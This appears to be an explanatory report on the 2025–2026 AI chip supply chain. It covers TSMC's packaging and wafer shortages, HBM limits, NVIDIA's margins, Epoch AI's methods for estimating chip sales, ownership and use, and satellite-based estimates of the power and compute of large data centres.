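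Packages are also growing. TSMC measures them against the area that a lithography machine can expose at once, about 858 square millimetres. Wei said in October that TSMC was mass-producing packages five times that size, which he believed nobody else could do, and was developing versions 9 and 14 times that size. By simple geometry, a 300 mm wafer fits about a dozen square interposers at five times the exposure area, but only three at 14 times. TSMC is therefore developing CoPoS, which replaces the round wafer with a rectangular panel that wastes less space at the edges.

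Intel's alternative, EMIB, embeds small pieces of silicon in the substrate only where two chips meet, so the package needs no large interposer. A newer version, EMIB-T, adds vertical connections through those pieces. Wei said in July that the technology looked good "according to the newspaper" and that he hoped it would succeed, because TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight that it limited his customers' growth. Intel still has to show that it can package the largest accelerators in volume.

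Wei's welcome also makes commercial sense. Intel can package dies that TSMC has made, so every accelerator that uses EMIB may still bring TSMC a wafer order. Orders packaged by other outside firms may do the same. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), a digest of a Taiwanese news report, describes NVIDIA and the cloud companies turning to Amkor, an American packaging company, and UMC, a Taiwanese foundry that specialises in older processes. *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026) reports that TSMC's packaging partners were expanding too. These alternatives reduce the dependence on TSMC for packaging but not for wafers.

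### Which shortage limited production

An accelerator needs all its components at once, so the scarcest one sets the output. For a chip with two processor dies and eight memory stacks:

accelerators = the smallest of (processor dies ÷ 2, HBM stacks ÷ 8, packages TSMC can assemble)

If there were dies for 500,000 accelerators, packaging for 450,000 and memory for 400,000, manufacturers could complete only 400,000. More packaging would not raise output until there was memory for more than 450,000, at which point packaging would become the limit.

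In September 2023 Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, blamed the shortage of AI chips on limited CoWoS packaging capacity and expected it to ease in about 18 months. Epoch AI finds that packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four American designers used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output. TSMC then expanded its CoWoS capacity, and the four designers' share of output fell to 80 to 85%.

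High-bandwidth memory (HBM) became scarcer as the packaging shortage eased. New US export controls closed the Chinese market, where Samsung alone had shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks in December 2024. The American chip designers were moving to chips with more memory, and in the second half of 2025 they took nearly all the HBM available. By contrast, they used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025. Phones, PCs and networking chips used much of the rest, so an AI company that needed more wafers could outbid the makers of those products without waiting for a new factory. Epoch AI concludes that packaging and then memory were the hard limits, and that processor dies were a softer one.

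Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* estimates these percentages by multiplying estimated chip production by the components in each chip, allowing for yield, and comparing the result with an estimate of total supply. An error of 10% in the total supply estimate could make a shortage look like spare capacity. Epoch AI has also published a higher figure for the four designers' share of CoWoS, over 90% for 2025 as a whole. The conclusion about memory is better supported than the exact shares, because suppliers are sold out and customers are offering to pay for factories.

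Wafers ran short too in 2026, as AI chips moved to the 3-nanometre process that phone makers also use. In January TSMC's management named its own wafer supply, ahead of electricity, as the main bottleneck for AI, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that 3-nanometre wafers, 2-nanometre wafers and CoWoS were all short by September. Chip-testing machines and power-management chips were also short, according to Wei. Data centres need these power-management chips in large numbers, and factories make them on decades-old processes.

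Nobody has published a reliable measure of the gap. In July, a Deutsche Bank analyst told Wei that his team assumed demand for 3-nanometre and finer chips was 30 to 50% above what TSMC could supply. Wei would not give a number but called the gap "very big". In October he said it was still large and that he could not tell whether it would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their orders while TSMC expanded.

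The wafer shortage will probably take longer to fix than the packaging shortage, because new factories take years to build and packaging equipment arrives in well under a year. TSMC can convert some 5-nanometre equipment to 3-nanometre work in the meantime. Its next 3-nanometre plant in Taiwan should start volume production in the first half of 2027, and another, which TSMC announced in October, should follow a year later. Further plants are due in Arizona and Japan.

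### CoWoS capacity and TSMC's spending

All the public figures for CoWoS capacity are estimates from outside TSMC. AsiaAI.FYI gives 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 and 260,000 by 2028. The Japanese securities firm Mizuho raised its forecast for 2026 from 120,000 to 140,000, according to TechNews' *對手看不到車尾燈！外資瑞穗證券上修台積電先進製程與先進封裝產能* (2026). *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) cites "market chatter" of at least 200,000 for 2027. The estimates agree that capacity is growing fast, but this is weak confirmation because they may well rely on information from the same suppliers.

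Chen also reported in July that equipment makers were still waiting for TSMC to divide its orders among them, and that delivery took at least seven to nine months. Machines ordered that month would have arrived between February and April 2027 at the earliest, and TSMC would then have had to install and test them.

The number of accelerators a wafer can supply depends on the size of their packages. At a dozen large interposers per wafer, 130,000 wafers a month would carry about 1.6 million packages before losses. If packages doubled in area, the same wafers would carry half as many or fewer.

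TSMC's accounts are much firmer evidence of its growth rate. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $46.7 billion, 41% more than a year earlier. Net profit rose 69% to NT$763 billion, or about $24 billion. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) confirms that this was a quarterly record. The company expected fourth-quarter revenue of $52.3 to $54.3 billion and full-year growth of about 44%.

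In July TSMC raised its planned capital spending for 2026 from the $52–56 billion it gave in January to $60–64 billion, and it kept that range in October. Wei attributed the increase first to rising demand and second to higher equipment prices, so some of it buys no extra capacity. About 70 to 80% of the budget goes to advanced processes. Another 10 to 20%, or roughly $6–13 billion, covers packaging, testing, mask-making and some other items, and TSMC declines to give a separate figure for packaging. It has given no figure for 2027. 张 collected analysts' forecasts for that year, which include $85 billion from Goldman Sachs and $90 billion from UBS.

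### How TSMC divides scarce capacity

TSMC relies partly on its customers' forecasts to decide how much capacity to build and who gets it. Customers share their product plans years ahead because they have to choose a process early. In a shortage, they have good reason to ask for more than they need. Wei said he believed every customer told him the truth, but "all the truth together is not a truth". TSMC therefore makes its own estimate of demand. It also talks to the cloud companies that buy its customers' chips, and it has sent staff to check construction and power supply at American data centres so that its chips do not end up in storage.

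TSMC can shift some equipment between processes, and it works with customers to balance the supply of accelerators with the supply of the CPUs that accompany them. Wccftech's *TSMC Is Pouring $56 Billion Into New Fabs* quotes Wei as saying that TSMC does not "pick-and-choose or play favorites". Outsiders cannot check this because TSMC does not publish customers' requests or its allocations.

Information about individual customers comes mostly from unnamed suppliers. They told Chen in September that NVIDIA and Apple still dominated TSMC's advanced processes and packaging. Apple competes mainly for wafers, since its phone processors use no HBM. The suppliers also said that Amazon's chip subsidiary, Annapurna, had obtained more 3-nanometre capacity after submitting more designs for manufacture. Google's position is harder to determine because its TPU orders go through design partners, including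 Broadcom. Chen's headline names the TPU and MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer, among the causes of the shifts in TSMC's capacity.

Morgan Stanley expects AMD's share of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity to rise in 2027 and NVIDIA's to fall, according to *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026). The bank reasons that AI agents, which carry out long tasks by running other software, need more ordinary processors, which AMD sells. A smaller share need not mean fewer chips if total capacity grows. For example, a customer whose share fell from 60% of 130,000 wafers a month to 50% of 200,000 would go from 78,000 wafers to 100,000.

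Scarcity also gives TSMC power over prices. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* reports that the company may raise its CoWoS prices by a fifth. In *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026), suppliers say the company has become more open about its bargaining position. Wei says he will not raise prices four- or fivefold, because customers could not survive it. The largest buyers can partly protect themselves by committing money long before delivery, as NVIDIA does on a very large scale.

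## Company accounts: who sells, owns and uses the chips

NVIDIA ended its quarter to 25 October 2026 with a reported $390 billion in supply commitments, which are promises to buy components and manufacturing capacity, up from $279 billion. This is about 13 times the production cost of everything NVIDIA sold that quarter, so the company is reserving several years of supply, or expects sales to keep rising, or both. Orders this large give suppliers a reason to expand, but they also tie up capacity that other chip designers might want. NVIDIA takes the risk that demand will fall before the parts arrive.

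### How NVIDIA earns so much from each chip

For the same quarter, NVIDIA reported revenue of $115.8 billion, slightly more than double the year before, with $107.6 billion of it from data centres. After production costs, it kept 74.8% of revenue (its gross margin), or about $87 billion, nearly twice TSMC's revenue for the third quarter.

Scarcity and software each account for some of that margin. In 2007 NVIDIA released CUDA, a set of tools for programming its GPUs to do work other than graphics, and researchers have built AI software on it ever since. A developer that switches to another company's chip has to rewrite or retune the code that depends on CUDA, then find any bugs this introduces. The largest developers can afford to do this. Anthropic, for example, runs its models on NVIDIA, Google and Amazon chips, but a small company with a few engineers has much less choice.

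NVIDIA also sells more of the equipment in a data centre than it used to. Networking equipment has made up 15 to 20% of its data-centre revenue in recent years, according to Epoch AI. Estimates of the price of a GB200 NVL72 rack range from $2.6 million (HSBC) to $3.5 million (SemiAnalysis). That is $36,000 to $49,000 per GPU, including the rack's CPUs, switches and cables.

### Turning revenue into a number of chips

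For NVIDIA, Epoch AI's method of working backwards from revenue comes to:

chips of one type = data-centre revenue × compute share × hardware share × share from that type ÷ average price

Suppose NVIDIA's data-centre revenue were $50 billion. If 84% came from compute, 97% of that from hardware, and 60% of the hardware revenue from B300s, B300 sales would be about $24.4 billion. At $43,000 each, NVIDIA would have sold about 570,000 B300s. Epoch AI's price range of $38,000 to $49,000 per chip implies sales of 500,000 to 640,000.

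These inputs vary in quality. NVIDIA reports the revenue. The split between chip types comes mostly from executives' remarks to investors, such as one that Blackwell was "nearly 70%" of data-centre compute revenue. Prices come from press reports and analysts, who disagree. Large customers also get discounts.

In late 2025 Jensen Huang, then NVIDIA's chief executive, gave sales figures that allow a rare check on outside estimates. He said that outside China the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) for $100 billion, and 6 million Blackwell GPUs. He was counting each of the two dies in a Blackwell package as a GPU, so 6 million GPUs means 3 million accelerators. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. Its Blackwell estimate was about 15% too low, a fairly good result for this method.

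The estimated number of Hopper chips is sensitive to the assumed price. Epoch AI puts Hopper revenue at about $126 billion. Dividing that by Huang's average of $25,000 gives about 5 million chips, while dividing by $30,000 gives 4.2 million. Epoch AI also found a bug in its code that had applied higher prices than intended for 2024 and 2025, which lowered its count of NVIDIA chips.

Google's TPUs take more steps because Google buys them from Broadcom for its own use. Broadcom's AI chip revenue in 2025 was about $20 billion, of which custom accelerators made up roughly 65%, or $13 billion. Epoch AI attributes about $12 billion of that to Google. To get a price, it adds up the cost of the processor die, memory, packaging and other parts, and then allows for Broadcom's margin:

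price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

A chip that costs $5,000 to make would sell for $12,500 at a 60% margin. Epoch AI considers margins from 50 to 65% plausible, which would put the price between $10,000 and about $14,300. At those prices, the whole $12 billion would have bought Google between 840,000 and 1.2 million chips. One research firm put the price of the seventh-generation TPU at $8,000, compared with Epoch AI's $12,000.

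The largest known error involved Amazon. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated, mainly by extrapolating from two big campuses, that Amazon had deployed 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. A month later Amazon announced that the number was just over 1.4 million. Epoch AI's estimate was about 1.8 times that figure, and it now uses Amazon's number. Most of the ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* extend by a factor of about 1.5 on either side of the central estimate. Epoch AI is most confident in its estimates for NVIDIA and least confident in those for Trainium.

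Converting these counts into H100e adds a different problem, because the unit compares chips by their 8-bit speed. About 1.5 Trainium2 chips make one H100e, but together they have roughly 50% more memory than an H100, so they may be worth more than the unit suggests for work limited by memory. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM* notes that the H100 does not support 4-bit numbers, which newer accelerators can use to answer requests faster. The conversion leaves out this advantage.

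In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index that includes memory and communication between chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year by this index, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times. An estimate of that capacity in H100e would have missed much of the growth.

### TPUs, Trainium and other rivals

By the end of 2025, companies had bought AI chips with a combined capacity of about 20 million H100e. The table combines Epoch AI's estimates for the main chip families. The last row is what remains after subtracting the others.

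| Chip family | Capacity sold by end of 2025 (H100e) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | over 13 million | about 65% |
| Google TPU | about 3.7 million | about 19% |
| Amazon Trainium2 | about 0.9 million | about 5% |
| AMD, Huawei and others | about 2 million | about 10% |

AMD sells GPUs on the open market, as NVIDIA does, but most of its accelerators have gone to Meta and Microsoft. Meta held AMD accelerators equivalent to about 460,000 H100s.

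NVIDIA's share of AI chip spending is larger than its share of compute. Epoch AI's price range for a GB200 works out to $13,000 to $17,000 per H100e, while a seventh-generation TPU costs Google about $5,200 per H100e and a Trainium2 costs Amazon about $6,100. Manufacturing costs explain little of this gap, since Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA's B200 costs about $6,400 to make and the TPU about $5,000. The comparison somewhat overstates the gap because NVIDIA's prices also cover design work and some server parts, while Epoch AI's figures for Google and Amazon are what those companies pay their manufacturing partners. Even so, a company that needs enough chips can save a lot by designing its own.

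Google is expanding its computing capacity fast. According to Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with the computing capacity of 2 million H100s. That is more than half the capacity of all the TPUs Google owned at the end of 2025. Broadcom's AI chip revenue was $16.7 billion in its latest reported quarter, more than three times the figure a year earlier, with $21.7 billion forecast for the next, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*.

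Google has also become a direct competitor to NVIDIA. It used to keep its TPUs in its own data centres and rent them out. SemiAnalysis' *TPUv7* describes how Google began selling whole systems, with Anthropic as a major customer for at least a million chips. Google also supplies a cloud joint venture with the investment firm Blackstone, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*. Morgan Stanley expects Google to sell 3.2 gigawatts of TPU systems in 2027, worth about $84 billion. Parekh reported in October 2026 that OpenAI planned to buy TPUs and that Oracle would become the first major cloud company besides Google to offer them.

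Other companies are following with their own designs, often through Broadcom. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* names OpenAI and Meta as customers whose custom chips are going into production. According to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, says that its newest TPU matches or beats NVIDIA's Vera Rubin. Tan is selling the product, and buyers will have to test the claim on their own models. Most of these programmes are still small. In December 2025, DIGITIMES forecast that 2026 shipments would be 3.3 million chips for Google, 1.5 million for Amazon, 600,000 for Meta and 330,000 for Microsoft.

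This competition does little to reduce dependence on TSMC. A customer that replaces NVIDIA's chips with TPUs gets chips from a different designer, probably at a lower price, but it still needs TSMC's wafers and packaging and memory from the same three companies.

### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI's sales dataset covers the chips that designers have delivered. A second dataset assigns those chips to owners, and a third estimates how much compute the leading AI developers use. The second and third each build partly on the one before, so an error in the sales figures can affect all three.

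Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google had the most. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100 equivalents, almost 4 million of them from TPUs, or a quarter of the world total. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or capacity they rent abroad.

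NVIDIA's chips are harder to assign to owners than Google's TPUs, because NVIDIA gives only a combined figure for its biggest customers, usually around half of data-centre revenue. Epoch AI divides this figure using estimates from Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia, then checks the result against each company's capital spending. For example, keeping Meta's share at 11% in 2025 would have meant that Meta was spending a smaller part of its budget on NVIDIA chips during an AI building boom, so Epoch AI raised the share to about 13%. Its other estimates for 2025 are about 21% for Microsoft, 9% each for Amazon and Google, and 7 to 8% for Oracle.

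These adjustments are reasonable but depend on judgement, so the combined share of the five is more reliable than the ranking of any two, especially Amazon and Google, which also buy large numbers of their own chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that it uses "ownership" informally, since investors may own part of a data centre or lenders may hold the chips as security for a loan.

### Who uses them

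Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) counts the computing capacity a developer can use for research, training and inference, whoever owns it, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware. The table gives its estimates for December 2025. The last column shows each estimate as a share of 16 million H100e, Epoch AI's central estimate of the capacity then in operation.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% interval | Share of operating compute |
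|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

OpenAI's figure has the best support. The company disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of capacity, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this into chips using NVIDIA's sales mix and the power each chip type needs. A separate calculation based on OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gives 1.64 million H100e, very close to the main estimate.

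Anthropic's figure rests largely on a leaked OpenAI memo to investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. The memo is a questionable source because OpenAI is a competitor. At 1.4 gigawatts, Anthropic would have had about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet its reported cloud spending was only 42% of OpenAI's. Both could be true if Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips. Amazon's big Trainium campuses in Indiana and Mississippi, which mostly serve Anthropic, also make a total above a million H100e believable.

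For Google DeepMind, the uncertainty lies in how Google divides its own chips. Google says that about half of its AI compute serves Google Cloud. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models account for 35% of that half and 57% of the other, so:

DeepMind's share = (0.50 × 0.35) + (0.50 × 0.57) = 46%

Google had about 3.4 million H100e in operation, of which Epoch AI estimates DeepMind had roughly 1.6 million. Epoch AI says this involves guesswork and that DeepMind's share could be anywhere from a third to two-thirds. Meta uses many of its chips to choose posts and advertisements, and Epoch AI assumes that between 33 and 80% of Meta's chips serve its AI lab.

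The five developers together used about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of operating compute, assuming the usual one-quarter delay between sale and operation. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) calculates that with a two-quarter delay, only about 12 million H100e would have been running, and the five developers' share would have been close to half.

Nobody has a full breakdown of the rest. Some of it runs Meta's and Google's advertising systems, and cloud companies rent some to smaller AI developers and other businesses. Some runs open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and models for video, biology and robotics. Some also runs OpenAI's models, which Microsoft offered to its own customers. OpenAI could not have reassigned those chips to research, and Epoch AI leaves them out of OpenAI's total, though their capacity may have equalled a quarter of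 it.

Judging by spending, the order may have changed by late 2026, but Epoch AI has not yet published comparable estimates for that period. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, compared with $6.8 billion on cloud compute in all of 2025.

### Renting from competitors

Anthropic gets much of its compute from companies that compete with it. Google and Amazon were its main suppliers in 2025, and both develop their own models. In 2026 it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis with the computing power of about 300,000 H100 chips, and part of the neighbouring Colossus 2. Colossus 1 has about half as much compute as SpaceXAI was using in December 2025.

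Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year for capacity at Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. If the money covered only Colossus 1, the price would be about $5.70 per H100e-hour, while Epoch AI assumes $1.20 to $1.50 for Meta's long-term contracts in 2025. The true rate is lower because the money also covers the Colossus 2 capacity, but Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic is paying a large premium. An installed cluster is valuable to a company whose demand is growing faster than anyone can build new clusters.

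A lab has reason to rent out chips it isn't using, because they earn nothing and lose value as faster generations arrive. Google rents or sells TPUs to Anthropic while competing with it, and it has also rented capacity from SpaceX. Meta signed deals with Google, Oracle and the specialist cloud companies CoreWeave and Nebius. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, has named Apple and the AI start-up SSI as other users of Google's TPUs, according to Constellation Research's *Custom AI processors mean Broadcom printed money in Q4*.

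These contracts can run for years. City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic arranged for about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027. Parekh puts Anthropic's total commitments tied to TPUs at roughly $400 billion. A long contract limits the owner's power to take chips back for its own lab, but the tenant still depends on the owner for repairs, expansion and eventually renewal. Anthropic and OpenAI reduce that risk by using several suppliers.

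### How concentration changes along the chain

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the companies' percentage shares:

index = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a market of 100 equal companies scores 100. Squaring gives large companies extra weight. The figures below come from applying this formula to the estimates for the end of 2025, except for the lithography row.

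| Layer | Main shares | Approximate index |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML 100% | 10,000 |
| Processor dies | TSMC about 90% or more | over 8,000 |
| Chip design | NVIDIA 65%, Google 19%, Amazon 5% | 4,600 |
| Ownership | Google 25%, four other hyperscalers 46% | 1,200–1,500 |
| Use | Five developers 38% | 320 from these five |

The ownership range allows for different splits between Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. Counting the remaining users would raise the index in the last row, but it would come close to the index for owners only if those users were few and very large.

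The chip supply chain becomes less concentrated towards the user because the later stages are easier to enter. Making EUV machines or advanced dies takes decades of built-up skill, and designing a competitive accelerator takes several years and a large customer. Buying chips mainly takes money. Renting them takes less money upfront, so thousands of companies can do it.

The index treats each layer separately, so it doesn't account for companies that operate in several. Google designs chips, owns more of them than anyone else, rents them to competitors and trains frontier models. Its 10% share of use understates its influence, because Google also owns some of the compute in the rows for Anthropic and OpenAI.

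Hyperscalers' share of chip ownership rose through 2025, although NVIDIA said that other customers led its growth in the quarter to January 2026. Google's recent shipments should raise its share among chip designers. Use is probably becoming more concentrated too, because Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, while the capacity of all AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI.

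## Satellite images and permits: the largest sites

Company accounts show roughly how many chips exist and who bought them, but rarely where they are. The largest sites are hard to hide, because a building that draws as much power as a small city usually has rows of cooling machines outside, and its owner normally has to apply for permits. Epoch AI uses satellite images and permits to compile its database of AI data centres. The database began in November 2025 with 13 American sites and about 15% of the world's AI compute, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). By September 2026 it covered 86 sites and an estimated 44%.

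### Finding a site and measuring its power

A search often starts with a news story that names only a county. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, in which each pixel covers ten metres, show freshly cleared land. Analysts need commercial images with pixels of 30 centimetres or less to count the fans on a cooling unit. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI scanned the county for cleared ground, found some large buildings, and matched them to Amazon buildings it already knew in Indiana.

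An AI data centre usually has cooling units, a row of backup generators and a substation nearby, which help distinguish it from a warehouse of the same size with the same pale roof, where there are loading bays and trucks instead. The generators pollute the air, so the owner needs an air-quality permit, which lists the number of generators and the power of each. Their combined power often matches the site's peak demand, though the largest new sites increasingly have less backup. Permit applications for gas turbines can also include blueprints and the number of buildings planned.

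Cooling equipment is a good guide to power because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. Epoch AI estimates the heat each unit can remove with a model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. Then:

IT power = heat removed per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. An image of a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model gives a total of 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute. The industry counts 3 gallons a minute as one "ton" of cooling, or 4.396 kilowatts, so the permit implies 212 megawatts.

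Few sites match that well. According to manufacturers' data, a unit's real capacity can be half or double the prediction, depending on how the operator runs it. Where Epoch AI had another figure for a site, the model's result was between 77% and 118% of it. But Epoch AI had tuned the model on those same figures, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new sites. Epoch AI gives a more cautious margin for its power estimates in general, which it expects to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

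The analysts also have to identify the equipment correctly. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

### Stargate Abilene, step by step

OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene has eight buildings. Epoch AI had six estimates of one building's total facility power, some from company reports and others from its own cooling and chip models. They ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and it settled on 147, which gives 105 megawatts of IT power when divided by a peak PUE of 1.4. In September 2026, Oracle's Clay Magouyrk told investors that the company had delivered six buildings with 618 megawatts, or 103 each, the figure Epoch AI now uses.

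The number of chips can be estimated from the power available to the servers. Epoch AI assumes that IT power is 1.14 times the power of the AI servers, which leaves each building about 90 megawatts for servers. SpaceX has disclosed that 110,000 GPUs of the same generation need about 210 megawatts, or 1.9 kilowatts each including their share of the server. At that rate, one Abilene building would hold about 47,000 GPUs. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, a log of changes to the database, implies 50,400, enough to fill 700 racks. A GPU in this type of rack counts as about 2.5 H100e, so each building provides about 127,000 H100e and the campus just over a million.

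Epoch AI estimates a site's cost by multiplying its IT power by $38 billion per gigawatt, of which $26 billion is for servers and networking and $12 billion is for land, buildings and utilities. This gives about $31 billion for Abilene's 824 megawatts. Epoch AI applies the same rate to every site, so its figures cannot show whether one company built more cheaply than another.

Dates depend more on judgement. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) treats the first building as fully operational from late September 2025, partly because the cars outside were neatly parked while trucks and construction equipment still surrounded the second. Epoch AI added the last two buildings, which account for a quarter of the site's listed power, on 1 November 2026, before anyone had confirmed them. It relied on a comparison with Building 3. In March, Building 8 had looked much as Building 3 did the previous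 September, and Epoch AI reckoned that Building 3 had taken another seven months to open. But its own timeline has Building 3 opening in late May, after eight months, which would move Building 8 to late November.

### The largest sites in November 2026

At the start of November, Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, ranked first in Epoch AI's data, with about 1,037 megawatts of IT power. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis had 946 megawatts and Abilene had 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. By the end of the month, Epoch AI had raised its figure for Colossus 2 to 1,246 megawatts, which put it first.

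| Site | Chip owner | IT power (MW) | Compute (H100e) | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 | 1,140 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 1,210 |

New Carlisle has 26% more power than Abilene but 20% less compute, because its Trainium2 chips do fewer 8-bit operations per watt than the NVIDIA Blackwell chips at Abilene and Colossus 2. Even before Colossus 2's latest expansion, it had the most compute, while New Carlisle had the most power. Power is the better measure of strain on the grid, while compute is the better measure of what a developer could train at a site, though measuring compute in H100 equivalents (H100e) undervalues Trainium2's large memory.

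The evidence for Colossus 2 is unusually strong. SpaceX's prospectus for its stock-market listing said three blocks of chips had server power of about 210, 220 and over 400 megawatts. Multiplying the total by 1.14 gives the 946 megawatts in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). The cooling units in the satellite images could support roughly 850 megawatts of IT power, and the gas turbines roughly 900. These figures are close enough to make the company's account believable.

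New Carlisle is harder to measure because Amazon cools its buildings with air and has no large fans outside to count. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) assumes that a building starts operating about five months after its roof is complete. The head of Amazon's cloud business provided one good check in October 2025, when he said that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana, a number that fits the first seven buildings. No similar statement confirms that the newest two buildings, which total 127 megawatts, are running. Without them, New Carlisle would have been behind Colossus 2 at the start of November as well.

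### Planned sites

Epoch AI lists a future site only if construction has started and completion looks likely. These are the largest by planned IT power:

| Site | Planned IT power (MW) | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | 2,263 | 2028 |
| New Carlisle | 1,925 | 2028 |
| Stargate New Mexico | 1,750 | 2028 |
| Meta Hyperion, Louisiana | 1,632 | 2028 |
| Colossus 2 | 1,531 | 2027 |

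The dates will probably slip, as earlier ones did. In November 2025 Epoch AI forecast when four sites would pass one gigawatt of total facility power: New Carlisle in January 2026, Colossus 2 in February, Prometheus in May and Abilene in July. Based on its later estimates and the usual PUE values, New Carlisle passed that mark in March, Colossus 2 in June and Abilene in November. Prometheus would still be short of it even with a PUE of 1.4. Epoch AI also expected Fairwater Wisconsin to be complete by September 2027, and now expects the second quarter of 2028. Its forecast of size was more accurate. It predicted that Colossus 2 would lead in 2026 with 1.4 million H100e, and the site had slightly more than that at the end of November.

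Companies' own timetables can be even less reliable. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares announcements with images of a 100-megawatt site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The developer, Khazna, announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April shows bare ground where part of the foundations should have been, and the eastern end still looked unfinished in August. Khazna first promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, then moved completion of the first phase to December 2026.

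### How fast the record grows

The compute of the largest site doubled about every seven months, or grew 3.3 times a year, from August 2024, when Colossus 1 opened, to mid-2026. Epoch AI fitted this trend to only about ten points, all estimates. When it randomly varied the sizes and dates within their likely errors, most of the growth rates fell between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year.

The record for power doubled every ten months, growing about 2.3-fold a year. Dividing the 3.3-fold annual growth in compute by 2.3 gives 1.4, so the record sites gained about 40% more compute per megawatt each year. Most of the growth in compute came from building larger sites, and the rest from more efficient chips. If a shortage of electricity stopped sites from growing, better chips alone would take about two years to double the compute record.

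In June 2026 Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at 1.1 million H100e and expected no site to have much more compute until the second half of 2027. Colossus 2 has kept growing and had 1.475 million at the end of November, almost exactly on the earlier trend. In August, Epoch AI projected that it would reach 1.8 million in early 2027. In the June forecast, Google's Goodnight site would take the record next, with 2 million in October 2027, when the trend would require about 4 million.

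Epoch AI expected growth to return to the trend when Hyperion and a campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, were finished, around the end of 2027. That now looks less likely, because in late October Epoch AI cut its projection for Cedar Rapids from 3.7 million H100e to 2.3 million. On the same day it changed its guess about the site's chips and listed Meta as the owner, which it marked as speculative. It logged no change to the site's planned power. Projections two years ahead depend heavily on which chips a company will be buying by then.

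### Huawei's site at Horinger

Satellite images are especially useful in China, where other information is scarcer. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) describe Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, as one of the largest data centres in China by AI compute. They estimated that it had about 7% of the compute of Colossus 2.
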